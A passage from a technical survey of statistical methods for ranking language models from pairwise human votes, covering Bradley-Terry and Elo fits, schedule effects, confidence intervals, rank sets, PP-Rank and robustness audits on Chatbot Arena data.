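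Strong transitivity fails in this table because B does much better than A against C. Weak transitivity holds, and the order A, B, C agrees with every head-to-head majority. The fit nevertheless ranks B above A because, by the theorem about equal schedules, it orders the models by average win rate, which is 64% for B and 60% for A.

Voting theorists call an option that beats every other option head to head a Condorcet winner. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five voters. Two of them rank the options A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But A beats B five to nothing, so A wins seven of its ten comparisons while C wins six, and Elo rates A highest.

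Changing the curve would not remove the conflict. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the curve, fits of this type sometimes go against a consistent set of majorities. They see this as a trade-off in which the fit respects a strong preference in one pair but goes against a weaker majority in another, and they do not consider their counterexamples pathological.

Under an equal schedule, B ranks above A when B's extra wins against all the other models add up to more than A's margin over B. In Xing's example at ε = 0.4, A beats B 60–40, a margin of 20 percentage points, but B beats C 28 points more often than A does, so B ranks higher. With three models, B has to make up the whole margin against C, but with 100 models it needs to do better than A by only about 0.2 points on average against the other 98. A 60–40 result between two neighbours therefore has very little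 effect on their order on a long leaderboard.

Whether B's first place is an error depends partly on what produced the win rates. In Xing's account, it is an error. The models have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0, and voters look at B against C ten times as closely as they look at A against C, so A's larger advantage over C shows up as a smaller majority. B then comes first because inattention made A against C look like a close contest. But the same win rates could equally have come from voters who looked carefully at every battle and found that A's answers, though usually a little better than C's, lose to them two times in five, while B's rarely do. In that case B's record against C reflects the quality of B's answers, and a ranking might reasonably reward it.

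The operator cannot tell from votes alone which account is true. Xing proves that any set of qualities is consistent with any table of win rates if voters may have a default leaning in each pair, for example towards a familiar format. If voters have no such leanings, the true order must agree with the majority in every pair, and then A is best. So calling the ranking an error requires an assumption about voters that the operator would have to check in some other way.

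Someone choosing between A and B for daily use wants the model that people prefer when they see both, which is A, and it is odd that removing C should be what puts A back in the lead. However, votes that form a cycle have no majority winner, so a ranking rule based on majorities needs some way to handle them, while an average always exists. The Bradley-Terry fit can also naturally be read as a summary of averages. Fang and colleagues note that, among all win matrices with the same mean scores, the Bradley-Terry one has the greatest entropy, which means that it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those averages.

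The order is best seen as a ranking of how models fare against the whole pool. On Arena's scale, a 21-point lead implies a 53% chance of winning, but for B against A that forecast is wrong under either account.

Changing the schedule is a poor way to put A first. At ε = 0.4, the operator could do it by showing A against B more than about 1.4 times as often as the other pairs, but the same method could favour any pair the operator chose, and weighting votes by inverse probability would cancel the effect. The operator could instead change what the fit minimises. Under the Bradley-Terry fit, the penalty for a vote that goes against the scores grows without limit as the score gap widens, so a lopsided pair can make the fit worse for other pairs. Lanctot and colleagues cap the penalty for any one vote at 1, which makes the total roughly a count of the votes that contradict the ranking. They prove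 that if there is a majority winner, minimising this total gives it the highest allowed score.

The capped penalty is no longer shaped like a bowl, so a standard search can settle on scores that don't minimize it. Lanctot and colleagues tried it on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, an archive of elections, sports results and other preference data. Where a majority winner existed, the search put it first at least 92% of the time in each size group up to 500 options, but only 56% of the time in larger sets. They also tested a bowl-shaped penalty that avoids the search problem, but in the five-voter example it ranks A first, just as Elo does. The capped scores also give only an order, not a forecast of win rates.

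A leaderboard can also do without any such repair if its votes meet a "low-noise" condition, which is looser than requiring the Bradley-Terry formula to hold. *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014) proves that both a form of win counting and the Bradley-Terry fit converge on an optimal ranking under this condition. It also gives a method based on a support vector machine, a standard classifier, that converges under an even looser condition.

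### What makes a reversal large or small

The largest error in these examples, 644 points, required a schedule in which only one chain of battles connected the two models. When few pairs link one group of models to another, an error on those pairs shifts a whole group, and no other votes correct it. Leaderboard data can be this sparse. Xing took a public set of 57,477 Arena battles between 64 models, dropped the ties and kept pairs with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group had 32 models and 74 of the 496 possible pairs, so each model was paired with about 4.6 others on average.

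When a leaderboard matches models of similar strength, strong and weak models seldom meet, so fewer pairs are compared directly. Lanctot and colleagues simulated contests of four among 20 players whose performance was their skill plus normally distributed noise. After 200 contests, almost every pair had met when contestants were drawn at random, but 15% of pairs had not when they were matched by skill. Elo came about as close to the true order as the capped method under random draws, but it did worse under matching by skill.

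Lopsided win rates matter because they turn small differences in percentage into large differences in score. In Tang and colleagues' example, if models 2 and 3 win 75% of their battles against model 5 instead of 99%, model 3's mistaken lead over model 2 drops from 644 points to 37, and at 70% it disappears. Errors from using the wrong curve depend even more on lopsided win rates. With three steps of 80%, the wrong curve can reverse two models whose true head-to-head rate is 64%. With two steps of 64%, the most it can reverse is a pair at 50.5%, a difference few people would notice. The curve is therefore a minor worry among the leading models on Arena, where win rates are close to even, and a more serious one for scores that depend on battles between very strong and very weak models.

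Reversals are more likely when scores are close, because the misfit only has to exceed a small true lead. They are also less harmful, because voters have almost no preference between the two models. The harmful cases are like the three above, where the lower-ranked model would win 60% or more of the direct votes.

When every pair has votes and the win rates are moderate, the choice of method may not affect the order. *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models build interactive data dashboards, ranks eight systems from 3,325 preferences that a judge model gave on 120 tasks. The logistic curve, the normal curve and the plain average win rate all gave the same order. Leaving out one topic at a time changed the order of up to two of the 28 pairs, so the choice of topics mattered more here than the choice of formula.

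## What the confidence intervals and the bootstrap still guarantee

The wrong orders described so far would appear even with unlimited votes. A real leaderboard also has sampling noise, so it shows an interval beside each score to indicate how far the score could have moved with a different set of votes. Two intervals that don't overlap support the conclusion that people prefer the higher model only if each interval contains its model's best-fitting score and the best-fitting scores put the models in the right order. The intervals address only the first condition. More votes make them narrower but don't make the second condition any more likely to hold.

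If the operator repeated the vote collection many times with the same models, schedule and kind of voter, about 95% of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the target score. When the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong, that target is the best-fitting score, because the estimate converges to it as votes accumulate.

### Three ways to compute an interval

In the earlier pair, A wins 60 battles against B, loses 30 and ties 10. A's share is 65%, which gives a gap of 108 Arena points.

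The oldest method uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total penalty, which measures how sharply the penalty curves at its lowest point. The sharper the curve, the more precisely the votes determine the gap. With two models, the Hessian is a single number, 100 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 22.75. The variance of the gap is 1/22.75, so its standard error is 0.21, or 36 Arena points. Going 1.96 standard errors each way gives a 95% interval of 36 to 179 points.

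This method assumes that the formula is true. It treats votes as varying around σ, the predicted chance of a win, with variance σ(1 − σ). That holds only if σ is the true win probability and every vote is either a win or a loss.

The sandwich interval replaces this assumption with a measurement. Each vote leaves a residual, h − σ, which is the difference between the result and the prediction. In the example, the wins leave 0.35, the losses −0.65 and the ties −0.15. The average squared residual is 0.2025, where the Hessian method assumed 0.2275, and the interval shrinks slightly to 40 to 175 points. For any number of models, the two variance formulas are

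inverse Hessian: V = H⁻¹, with H = Σ σ(1 − σ) x xᵀ

sandwich: V = H⁻¹ M H⁻¹, with M = Σ (h − σ)² x xᵀ

Both sums run over the votes, and x is the vote's row in the logistic regression. The sandwich gets its name because M sits between two copies of H⁻¹. If the formula is true and there are no ties, M and H are equal on average, and the sandwich gives the same answer as the inverse Hessian.

The bootstrap needs no variance formula. The operator randomly draws as many votes as the dataset contains, with replacement, so some votes appear more than once and others not at all. The operator then refits the scores, repeats the process a hundred times or more, and measures how much each score varies. The resampled votes have, on average, the same win rates as the real ones, whether or not those rates fit the Bradley-Terry formula, so the bootstrap does not assume that formula either. It treats the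 collected votes as a stand-in for the population of votes, which causes most of its difficulties.

Arena's handling of ties and weights makes the inverse Hessian a poor choice even if the formula is true. If a share t of a pair's battles are ties, counting each as half a win reduces the variance of a vote by t/4. Sargent and colleagues simulate votes with 27.5% ties to match Arena's rate. At that rate, the variance for an even pair falls from 0.25 to 0.18, so an inverse-Hessian interval is about 17% too wide. Weights make the interval too narrow, because the Hessian counts a vote with a weight of 10 as ten separate votes. The sandwich handles weights correctly because it squares each one in M.

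### Misfit moves the centre more than the width

Suppose that a pair's true win rate is P and the fit predicts σ. Leaving ties aside, the average squared residual is

P(1 − P) + (P − σ)²

and the inverse Hessian assumes σ(1 − σ). With a true rate of 64.7% and a fitted rate of 60.3%, the first expression is 0.2303 and the second is 0.2394. Widths depend on the square root of the variance, so the correct interval is about 2% narrower than the one that assumes the formula.

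The error in the centre is far larger. A win rate of 64.7% corresponds to a gap of 105 points, but the fit gives 73. The 32-point difference is more than twice the width of the leader's interval in LMArena's sample output (1118 to 1131).

The per-game variances behind the sandwich and inverse-Hessian intervals differ by (P − σ)(1 − 2σ), where P is the true win probability and σ is the fitted one. This difference is close to zero when the fit predicts a nearly even contest, so the inverse-Hessian interval has about the right width for such pairs even if the prediction is wrong. Similar sandwich and inverse-Hessian intervals are therefore weak evidence that the formula fits.

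### Confident intervals in the wrong order

Tang and colleagues ran the bootstrap on their five-model example, in which model 2 beats model 3 in 60% of votes but is rated far below it because of the schedule. They generated 10,000 votes on the four scheduled pairs, resampled them 100 times and calculated Elo scores for each resample. They reported 90% intervals, from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

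| Model | Best-fitting score | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.48 | 4.86 to 5.33 |
| 3 | 4.60 | 4.18 to 4.68 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.72 to 1.17 |
| 4 | 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.31 |
| 5 | 0 | fixed at 0 |

The bottom of model 3's interval is about 520 Arena points above the top of model 2's. Both intervals contain their best-fitting scores, so the bootstrap worked as intended for these two models. Four times as many votes would halve the widths and make the wrong order look even more certain. Model 1's interval doesn't contain its best-fitting score. This can happen by chance, but Elo's gradual updates may also have left the rating too low. Elo also adds noise, and model 4's interval is almost three times as wide as a direct fit to 2,500 votes per pair would give.

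When strong transitivity fails, the fit can rank a model above one that beats it, even if every pair gets the same number of votes. In Xing's three-model example, A beats each rival 60% of the time, but the fit puts B first by 21 points. With 5,000 votes on each pair, the sandwich interval for B's lead runs from about 13 to 30 points, so it excludes zero even though A beats B. The inverse-Hessian interval is less than 1% narrower.

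When strong transitivity holds and every pair has equal weight, intervals that separate two models are good evidence of which is better, even if the Bradley-Terry curve is wrong. Checking strong transitivity requires testing the votes, because the intervals don't show whether it holds.

### The bootstrap and the sandwich in practice

Chiang and colleagues compared sandwich and bootstrap confidence intervals in their 2024 LMSYS paper by replaying 213,576 Chatbot Arena votes. The intervals were often indistinguishable by eye. In small samples, the sandwich intervals were wider but more stable. They became narrower than the bootstrap intervals in large samples, so the team chose the sandwich.

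They also ran simulations to check coverage, which is how often an interval contains its target. Coverage was close to the intended level regardless of the number of models. But they generated the votes from Bradley-Terry scores, so the test shows that the intervals work when the formula is true. When they replayed real votes, they measured coverage against the scores fitted to the full dataset, which checks the intervals for the best-fitting scores and not the order of the models.

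Arena-Rank, the package behind the current leaderboards, uses closed-form confidence intervals, whereas the older public code used the bootstrap. LMArena attributes part of a more than thirtyfold speedup to this change. Its announcement does not specify whether these intervals use the sandwich variance estimator, a choice that matters for weighted votes with ties.

### How real votes break the bootstrap's conditions

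Resampling votes one at a time gives confidence intervals of the right width if each vote is an independent draw from the same population. Votes on public leaderboards violate this condition in several ways.

Confidence intervals that treat votes as independent can be too narrow, because people vote more than once. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 each. If two votes by the same person are correlated, for example because that person always prefers short answers, the second adds less information than a vote from a stranger. With m votes per person and a correlation of ρ between their residuals, the variance is multiplied by roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, 2.7 votes each would widen the intervals by only 8%, but 50 votes each would make them 2.4 times as wide. Heavy voters therefore matter much more than the average suggests,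 and Chiang and colleagues easily found 25 ordinary users with at least 50 votes each.

They also tested a filter for anomalous users, which compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs. In a trial with 25 anomalous and 25 normal users, its stricter setting flagged 13 anomalous users and one normal user. A filter like this can remove some spam, but it doesn't remove the correlation among ordinary repeat voters.

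The remedy is to resample people, keeping all of each person's votes together. The sandwich estimator has an equivalent version that adds up each person's residuals before squaring them. The public Arena data that *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyses does not identify the voters, so Arena would have to do either calculation itself. The tests in the next section cover how much extra scatter Arena's votes show.

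In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) show how much the choice of sampling unit can matter. Their data are answers from 15 models to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with 100 phrasings of each prompt. When they treated every answer as an independent observation, the models were clearly distinguishable, but when they treated the subjects as the sample, the models' intervals overlapped and three models could each have been fourth. The narrower intervals from treating answers as independent apply only to that set of questions and phrasings. Similarly, an interval from resampled votes estimates how much the scores would vary with more votes from much the same people, not with votes from a new crowd.

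The operator may also use earlier votes to choose later pairs, which can bias the estimates. Suppose models A and B are equally likely to win, and the operator shows the pair a second time only if A wins the first vote. Half the time A's estimated win rate is 0, and otherwise it averages 75%, so the expected estimate is 37.5% when the true rate is 50%. Resampling the votes cannot reveal this bias, because it treats the number of votes on each pair as unrelated to the results.

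The founders' adaptive sampling rule chose each pair in proportion to how much another vote would shrink that pair's interval. In their simulation, random sampling needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate the win matrix to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the scores. For a leaderboard that publishes scores, the rule saved few votes and made sampling more complicated.

Order can matter for other reasons. Tang and colleagues calculated Elo ratings for online chess players from 100 random reorderings of their games. The ratings from the original order were an outlier among these (p = 0.01), so the games did not behave like draws from one fixed population.

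Ranks bring a further difficulty even if every vote is independent, because a tiny change in scores can make a rank jump, as Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) point out in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*. If two models have exactly equal best-fitting scores, one will still lead in the collected votes by luck, and the resamples will centre on that lead. If the first model leads by d standard errors, with d negative when it trails, it will be ahead in a share of about Φ(d) of the resamples, where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Over repeated datasets this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and it does not settle at one half however many votes are collected. In one dataset in ten, the first model will be ahead in either more than 95% or fewer than 5% of resamples, even though the two are tied.

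### From score intervals to rank sets

Arena derives ranks from the score intervals instead of bootstrapping them. It sets a model's best possible rank at one plus the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above its own, and its worst possible rank at one plus the number of other models whose intervals have upper ends above its lower end. The range from best to worst is the rank spread, a type of rank set.

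Suppose A's interval is 1118 to 1131, B's is 1110 to 1124 and C's is 1095 to 1112. A's interval overlaps B's but not C's, so A could be 1st or 2nd. B's overlaps both, so B could be anywhere from 1st to 3rd. C's overlaps only B's, so C could be 2nd or 3rd. Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. A and C would therefore be tied, because both could be 2nd, even though A's interval is entirely above C's.

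Arena describes no correction for applying the rule to many models at once. Suppose that 100 models have exactly the same true score and their estimates have independent errors with the same standard error. Two 95% intervals fail to overlap when the estimates are more than 3.92 standard errors apart, which happens less than 1% of the time for any one pair. But there are 4,950 pairs, and the highest and lowest of the 100 estimates are on average 5 standard errors apart, so the rule would usually separate at least one pair of equal models. Limiting the chance of any such error to 5% would require a gap of about 6 standard errors.

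A marginal guarantee covers one chosen model, which is enough for someone checking whether that model is in the top ten. Reading the whole table requires a simultaneous guarantee, which covers every model at once.

Chiang and colleagues recognised this. Their formal ranking method used a single region for all the scores, based on the chi-square distribution, so that all of them would fall inside it together with the stated probability. They noted that the correction made the intervals wider and reported both corrected and uncorrected versions. For 100 models, this method makes each interval more than five times as wide as an uncorrected one, whereas dividing the 5% error rate equally among the models widens the intervals by about 78%.

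Intervals for individual scores are also the wrong starting point. Only differences between scores have meaning, so the operator must fix a reference, and the interval widths depend on which reference they choose. In Tang and colleagues' example, Model 5's interval has zero width because they set its score to zero in every resample. Chatbot Arena for a time fixed Mixtral-8x7B's score at 1,114. Anchoring every resample to a model with few votes widens the intervals of all the other models without changing the evidence about their order.

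Avelar Menendez and colleagues therefore build intervals for the differences between models. If the interval for A minus B is entirely above zero, A ranks above B. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models shown to be better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number shown to be worse. Neuhof and Benjamini also find rank ranges this way, by testing both directions for every pair. They control the overall error rate with Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with the error rate divided by the number of tests, the next with the rate divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

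They also suggest an indifference margin, which counts a model as better only if its lead exceeds a chosen size. This would suit a large leaderboard, where enough votes can make a 5-point lead statistically clear even though it corresponds to a predicted win rate of only 50.7%. A margin could also allow for small errors from a false formula, if the operator had some estimate of their size.

### PP-Rank

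Rankings on Arena's narrower leaderboards remain uncertain even without these corrections. Sargent and colleagues report that in October 2026, the top model on Arena's math leaderboard had a rank set of 1 to 29. The rank sets for the top five models contained 27 possible ranks on average.

Prediction-Powered Ranking (PP-Rank) is designed to narrow such sets without giving up the guarantee. It combines the human votes with predictions from a judge model, which can grade as many extra prompts as the operator can afford. The judge's predictions may differ from people's preferences, so PP-Rank uses the human votes to correct them.

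In the balance condition, each vote contributes its residual, added to one model's score equation and subtracted from the other's. Write g for this contribution. PP-Rank chooses the scores that solve

(1/N) Σ λ g(judge, extra prompts) + (1/T) Σ [ g(human vote) − λ g(judge, same battle) ] / π = 0

The first sum covers every pair of models on N extra prompts. The second covers the T human votes, each divided by π, the probability of drawing that pair at that moment. The judge's two contributions cancel on average, so a biased judge does not shift the target. The multiplier λ controls how much the judge counts, and PP-Rank estimates the λ that minimises the total variance of the scores. Setting λ to zero would leave only the human votes, so in large samples using the judge cannot increase that total variance.

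Sargent and colleagues prove that the resulting scores are normally distributed around the scores that fit best when every pair counts equally, whether or not the Bradley-Terry formula is true. Their proof covers sampling that depends on past votes, as long as the sampling probabilities settle down over time and every pair keeps some minimum chance of being drawn. The operator must also choose the pair before seeing the vote, and no model may win every battle against another.

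These conditions exclude some of the earlier failures, such as the four-pair schedule in Tang and colleagues' example, where most pairs have no chance of meeting. Once every pair has a chance, the target is the equal-schedule fit, so in Xing's example PP-Rank would still confidently place B above A. The proof also assumes that prompts and voters' preferences are independent from one battle to the next, which repeat voters violate. Retired models also violate the conditions, because they have no chance of meeting newer ones.

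To rank the models, PP-Rank estimates how the errors in the scores vary together. It then simulates such errors many times and records the largest error among all the pairwise differences, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of that largest error sets the width of every difference interval. In large samples, all the intervals then hold simultaneously with 95% probability, as do the rank sets and any statements about which models are in the top k. This method accounts for the correlations between differences, so it is less conservative than treating the 4,950 pairs as separate tests.

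Sargent and colleagues tested the method with ten models' answers to about 64,000 prompts, after setting some aside for tuning. A reward model, which scores answers, replaced the human voters, and the average of ten other models' scores served as the judge. Each simulated experiment had 10,000 votes and 30,000 extra prompts. Every policy drew a tenth of its pairs at random. They measured how often intervals meant to have 90% coverage contained the true value for each of the 45 differences between models, and reported the lowest rate.

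| How the operator chose the other pairs | Human votes, unweighted | Human votes, weighted | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the five current leaders | 40% | 88% | 88% |
| Favouring close scores | 50% | 87% | 88% |
| The Arena founders' rule | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Favouring the top 30% of models | 72% | 88% | 88% |

Coverage is low in the unweighted column because the reward model's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The fit therefore approaches a different target under each sampling schedule, and the intervals narrow around the wrong one. The founders' rule avoids the low coverage because it sampled the pairs almost equally in this simulation. Using the judge alone gave a minimum coverage of 0% under every schedule.

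The gains in precision were moderate. When the operator concentrated on the five leaders, PP-Rank's score intervals were 19% narrower than those from weighted human votes alone, and its rank sets were 10% narrower. It recovered the exact order of all ten models in 36% of trials, compared with 29% for weighted human votes. In a separate test, the operator sampled to identify the best model, and success meant proving that one model was first and the other nine were not. PP-Rank succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 52% for weighted human votes under the same sampling and 38% with uniform sampling. The judges may agree with a reward model more than they would with real people, so gains on a public leaderboard could be smaller.

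A better judge also lets the operator show fewer expensive battles. In a second simulation with four models, PP-Rank cut costs by 53% at about the same precision when the judge knew the true preference probabilities. With a judge halfway between perfect and useless, the saving was 14%. Human votes remain necessary. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of drawing a pair falls to zero, no well-behaved estimator of that pair's win rate can have an error that shrinks at the usual rate, with the square root of the total number of votes.

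### Dropping a few votes

A ranking can be fragile even when the formula is correct and the intervals are valid. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. They estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to check whether the ranking changed. Any reversal they report is therefore real, but the method can miss others.

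In the public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, dropping two votes replaced the top model, GPT-4-0125-preview, with GPT-4-1106-preview. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have a large effect because their residuals are large. If the fit gives a model a 90% chance of winning, a win leaves a residual of 0.1 and a loss leaves −0.9, so one loss offsets nine wins.

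Two nearly tied models change places easily, and the intervals should already show that they are close. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the audit on ranks based on bootstrap intervals. Dropping 29 votes, or 0.05%, changed the set of models that shared first place. When they instead dropped 1% of the votes at random, the top-scoring model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials.

A lead of several standard errors can disappear when a small fraction of votes is removed, because random errors partly cancel while removals chosen to shrink the lead all add up. Let s be the standard deviation, over all N votes, of one vote's influence on the gap between two models. The standard error of the gap is then about s√N. Dropping k chosen votes, each with influence cs, moves the gap by kcs, so a lead of z standard errors disappears after about z√N/c removals. Most votes involve neither model and barely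 affect the gap, so an upset could easily have ten times the typical influence (c = 10). In that case, removing about 48 of 57,477 votes would erase a lead of two standard errors. With 1.5 million votes it would take about 245 removals, a smaller percentage of the total.

This makes percentages a poor way to compare leaderboards of different sizes. Huang and colleagues had to remove 2.7% of the votes to change the leader on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert votes. They suggest that the experts and the better questions explain its stability. Part of the difference must come from its size, since it has only 3,355 votes. But changing the leader also took 92 removals rather than two, so the lead was more secure.

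Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) extend the audit to other changes in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. Reversing votes had a larger effect than removing them, and three reversals changed the top model in the same Arena data. They also used a harder test, which required the lower of two neighbouring models to finish above the other with no overlap between their intervals. For the models ranked 22nd and 23rd, this took 19 removals, while swapping their scores took two. Across their datasets, the harder test needed about 13 times as many changes on average.

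The audit then removed whole models. Removing the most influential one, which appeared in 6.2% of the Arena votes, moved 28 others by up to ten places. Some of this movement would occur even if the formula were true, because removing a model's battles makes the remaining scores noisier. The audit does not separate this movement from the effect of a false formula.

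## Tests of the formula on real Arena votes

To test the Bradley-Terry formula directly, researchers add information to the fit and measure whether its predictions improve by more than chance. If the formula is true, one score per model already captures all the information in past votes about who will win, so adding more can help only by luck. Researchers have run several such tests on Arena's public votes, and almost all reject the formula. With more than a million votes, though, a test can detect a misfit too small to matter, so each result needs an effect size as well as a p-value.

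### Adding terms to the fit

Tang and colleagues used the same 1.5 million Arena battles in which they found an uneven schedule. They randomly swapped the two sides of each battle, to remove any advantage of position, and split the battles randomly in half. From the first half they calculated two extra numbers for every battle in the second half, then fitted the formula to the second half with and without them. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the two total penalties. If the formula is true, the statistic should be around 2, one for each extra number. With the 25% allowance they added for the many scores in the fit, it should exceed 17 about once in a thousand tests.

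The first test added the two models' scores from the other half of the battles to the formula. It did not reject the formula for Arena, but it had almost no chance of doing so. The fit already chooses a free score for each model, so adding any multiple of the gap between the old scores changes nothing. That leaves only the sum of the old scores, which is the same for both sides and so cannot favour either once the sides are in random order.

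The second, sharper attempt rejected the formula. Each model i gets two numbers, u_i and v_i, learned from the first half, and the extra terms for a battle between i and j are u_i v_j and u_j v_i. The difference between these terms can represent a cycle, which no set of scores can do. If u and v are a model's coordinates on a plane, the difference is positive when model j lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from model i, so three models equally spaced around a circle each beat the next.

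The strength of the evidence against the formula is unclear because the paper's summary of eight datasets lists a statistic of 73.1 and a p-value of 0.001 for Arena, and the two don't match. Under the distribution the paper describes, 73.1 corresponds to a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint. The formula fails whichever figure is correct, even after doubling the p-value because this was the second attempt.

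Both versions assume that the extra numbers are independent of the votes in the second half, an assumption that Arena's early adaptive sampling could break. A third test therefore uses the two models' Elo ratings just before each battle, calculated only from earlier battles, as the extra numbers. The statistic was 872 when the ratings adjusted slowly and 819 when they adjusted quickly, and both p-values were below 10⁻¹⁰.

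This third result, the statistic of 872, is probably evidence more against the assumption of fixed strengths than against the logistic curve. A running rating adds information to a fixed score mainly when a model's results drift over time, for example because the company has changed the model behind a name or because new users bring different prompts.

Dividing half of each statistic by the number of battles gives the improvement in the average penalty per battle. For 73.1, over about 747,000 battles, the improvement is 0.00005. For 872, over all the battles, it is 0.0003. Elo's improvement over predicting 50% for every battle is at least a hundred times as large, lowering the average penalty by about 0.03 from 0.6931.

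### Prediction without the formula

A false formula can still predict as well as the available alternatives. Tang and colleagues ran several rating methods through the battles in order, predicting each result from the earlier ones. On the Arena data, Elo's average penalty was 0.6607, where lower is better. The penalty was 0.6619 for a method that uses only each pair's win rate so far, and 0.6611 for an extension of Elo that gives each model eight numbers and can represent cycles.

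The comparison is not quite fair to the flexible methods. A method's total penalty is the penalty its best settings would have incurred in hindsight, plus the extra penalty it incurs while learning those settings. With 129 models there are 8,256 pairs, and the pairwise method has to learn each pair's win rate separately from an average of about 180 battles. It starts every pair at 50%, as if ten battles had already split evenly. Elo has only 129 scores to learn and gets about 23,000 battles for each. The penalty from a slightly wrong formula can therefore be smaller than the penalty from the extra learning.

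For the extension with cycles, they removed the added penalty from learning by comparing the best settings in hindsight. The two baselines were very close on Arena, which they single out among their dense datasets for this reason. The same comparison can detect a large misfit. On results from 27 deck types in the card game Hearthstone, the extension had a penalty of 0.6847 against Elo's 0.6898. That difference is more than ten times the one on Arena, where Elo had the lower penalty. So Arena's votes depart from the formula, but any cycles in them help little in predicting the next vote.

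### Loops that do not close

Xing applied the loop test to the sparse graph described earlier, which has 32 models, 74 pairs, 43 independent loops and 15,001 votes, excluding ties. The test measures the cyclic part's share of the total squared log-odds, with each pair weighted by its number of votes.

The cyclic share was 4.2%. Sampling noise would produce some cyclic share even if the formula were true. To estimate how much, Xing generated 2,000 sets of votes from the fitted scores, with the real number of votes on each pair. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and exceeded 3.5% in only one in twenty. The p-value for the real votes was 0.008. An ordinary likelihood-ratio test gave a statistic of 70.6, where about 43 would be expected if the formula were true, and a p-value of 0.007.

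More than half of the apparent misfit is therefore noise. With that noise subtracted, the formula loses an estimated 0.0013 bits per vote. By the same approximation, using the observed win rates instead of an even 50% for every pair gains roughly 0.09 bits per vote, so the scores lose between 1% and 2% of the information in the votes about the pairs.

As in the four-model table, a cyclic part can arise without majorities that go in a circle. The evidence also depends on how ties are handled. Without ties, the result holds when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 or 200 instead of 100 (p = 0.046 and 0.008). Counting each tie as half a win, as Arena does, raises the p-value to 0.06, and including sparser pairs raises it further. The likely reason is that half wins pull every win rate toward 50%, which shrinks the signal. So the test rejects the formula on these votes without ties, but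 the evidence against it is weaker when ties count as half wins.

### Formulas with more room

If one score per model is too few, a formula with more parameters should predict better. The most obvious gap in the Bradley-Terry formula is that it has no outcome for ties. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted 30 formulas to 1,374,996 Arena battles between 129 models, of which 20.4% were ties.

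Two of the older formulas for ties were their starting point. In Rao and Kupper's version, a voter declares a tie when the noisy difference that he or she perceives is below a threshold. Davidson's version gives the three outcomes these relative weights, where d is the score gap:

i wins: e^(d/2), j wins: e^(−d/2), tie: ν

Each outcome's probability is its weight divided by the sum of the three weights. With ν = 0.5, two equal models tie in 20% of battles, and models 200 Arena points apart tie in about 18%.

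Both formulas use one tie constant for the whole leaderboard, and this fits badly. For a typical pair, with pairs weighted by their votes, the predicted number of ties was off by 104 under Rao and Kupper's formula and by 110 under Davidson's. Ameli and colleagues then let the constant differ between pairs by giving each model ten parameters of its own, and the errors fell to 23 and 26. When they fitted the formulas to 90% of the votes and predicted the rest, the ten parameters per model cut the error in ties from 67 to 32 for Rao and Kupper's formula and from 70 to 31 for Davidson's, so some models do attract more ties than others. With twenty parameters per model, the formulas fit the known votes even better, but the errors on new votes rose to 66 and 73 because the formulas had also fitted noise.

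Their second extension concerns decisiveness. It treats each model's performance as varying from battle to battle, and lets these variations be correlated between models. If two models tend to do well and badly together, the difference between them varies less, and the same score gap yields a more lopsided vote. A win probability then depends on

(score of i − score of j) / √(variance of the difference)

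so the decisiveness of a pair is one divided by that square root. For the Bradley-Terry formula with ties as half wins, this raises the count of fitted numbers from 129 to 645. The typical error in a pair's wins fell from 29.7 to 17.4 on the votes used for fitting. On held-out votes it fell only from 27.4 to 27.1, and another measure of fit got slightly worse. (The held-out votes are a tenth of the data, so only the errors within each set are comparable.) That is weak evidence about decisiveness. It may vary in ways that this formula cannot learn reliably from votes alone.

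The 30 formulas produced nearly the same rankings. The rank correlation between any two rankings was between 0.96 and 1. At 0.96, two rankings disagree on 2% of model pairs, or about 165 of 8,256. The disagreements were mostly in the lower half of the table, and the leading models kept the same order.

### Related models are judged more decisively

Votes alone don't identify which pairs are unusual, because a separate decisiveness for every pair would fit almost any table. The test needs information from outside the votes. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used the models' family relations. They labelled each pair before looking at any votes. A version pair consists of two releases of one model, such as GPT-4 from March and June 2023. A size pair has two sizes from one generation, and a same-lab pair has two generations from one company. All other pairs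 are unrelated. They then fitted

log-odds of i beating j = k × (score of i − score of j)

with one multiplier k for each kind of relation, and k = 1 for unrelated pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula is true, every multiplier is 1.

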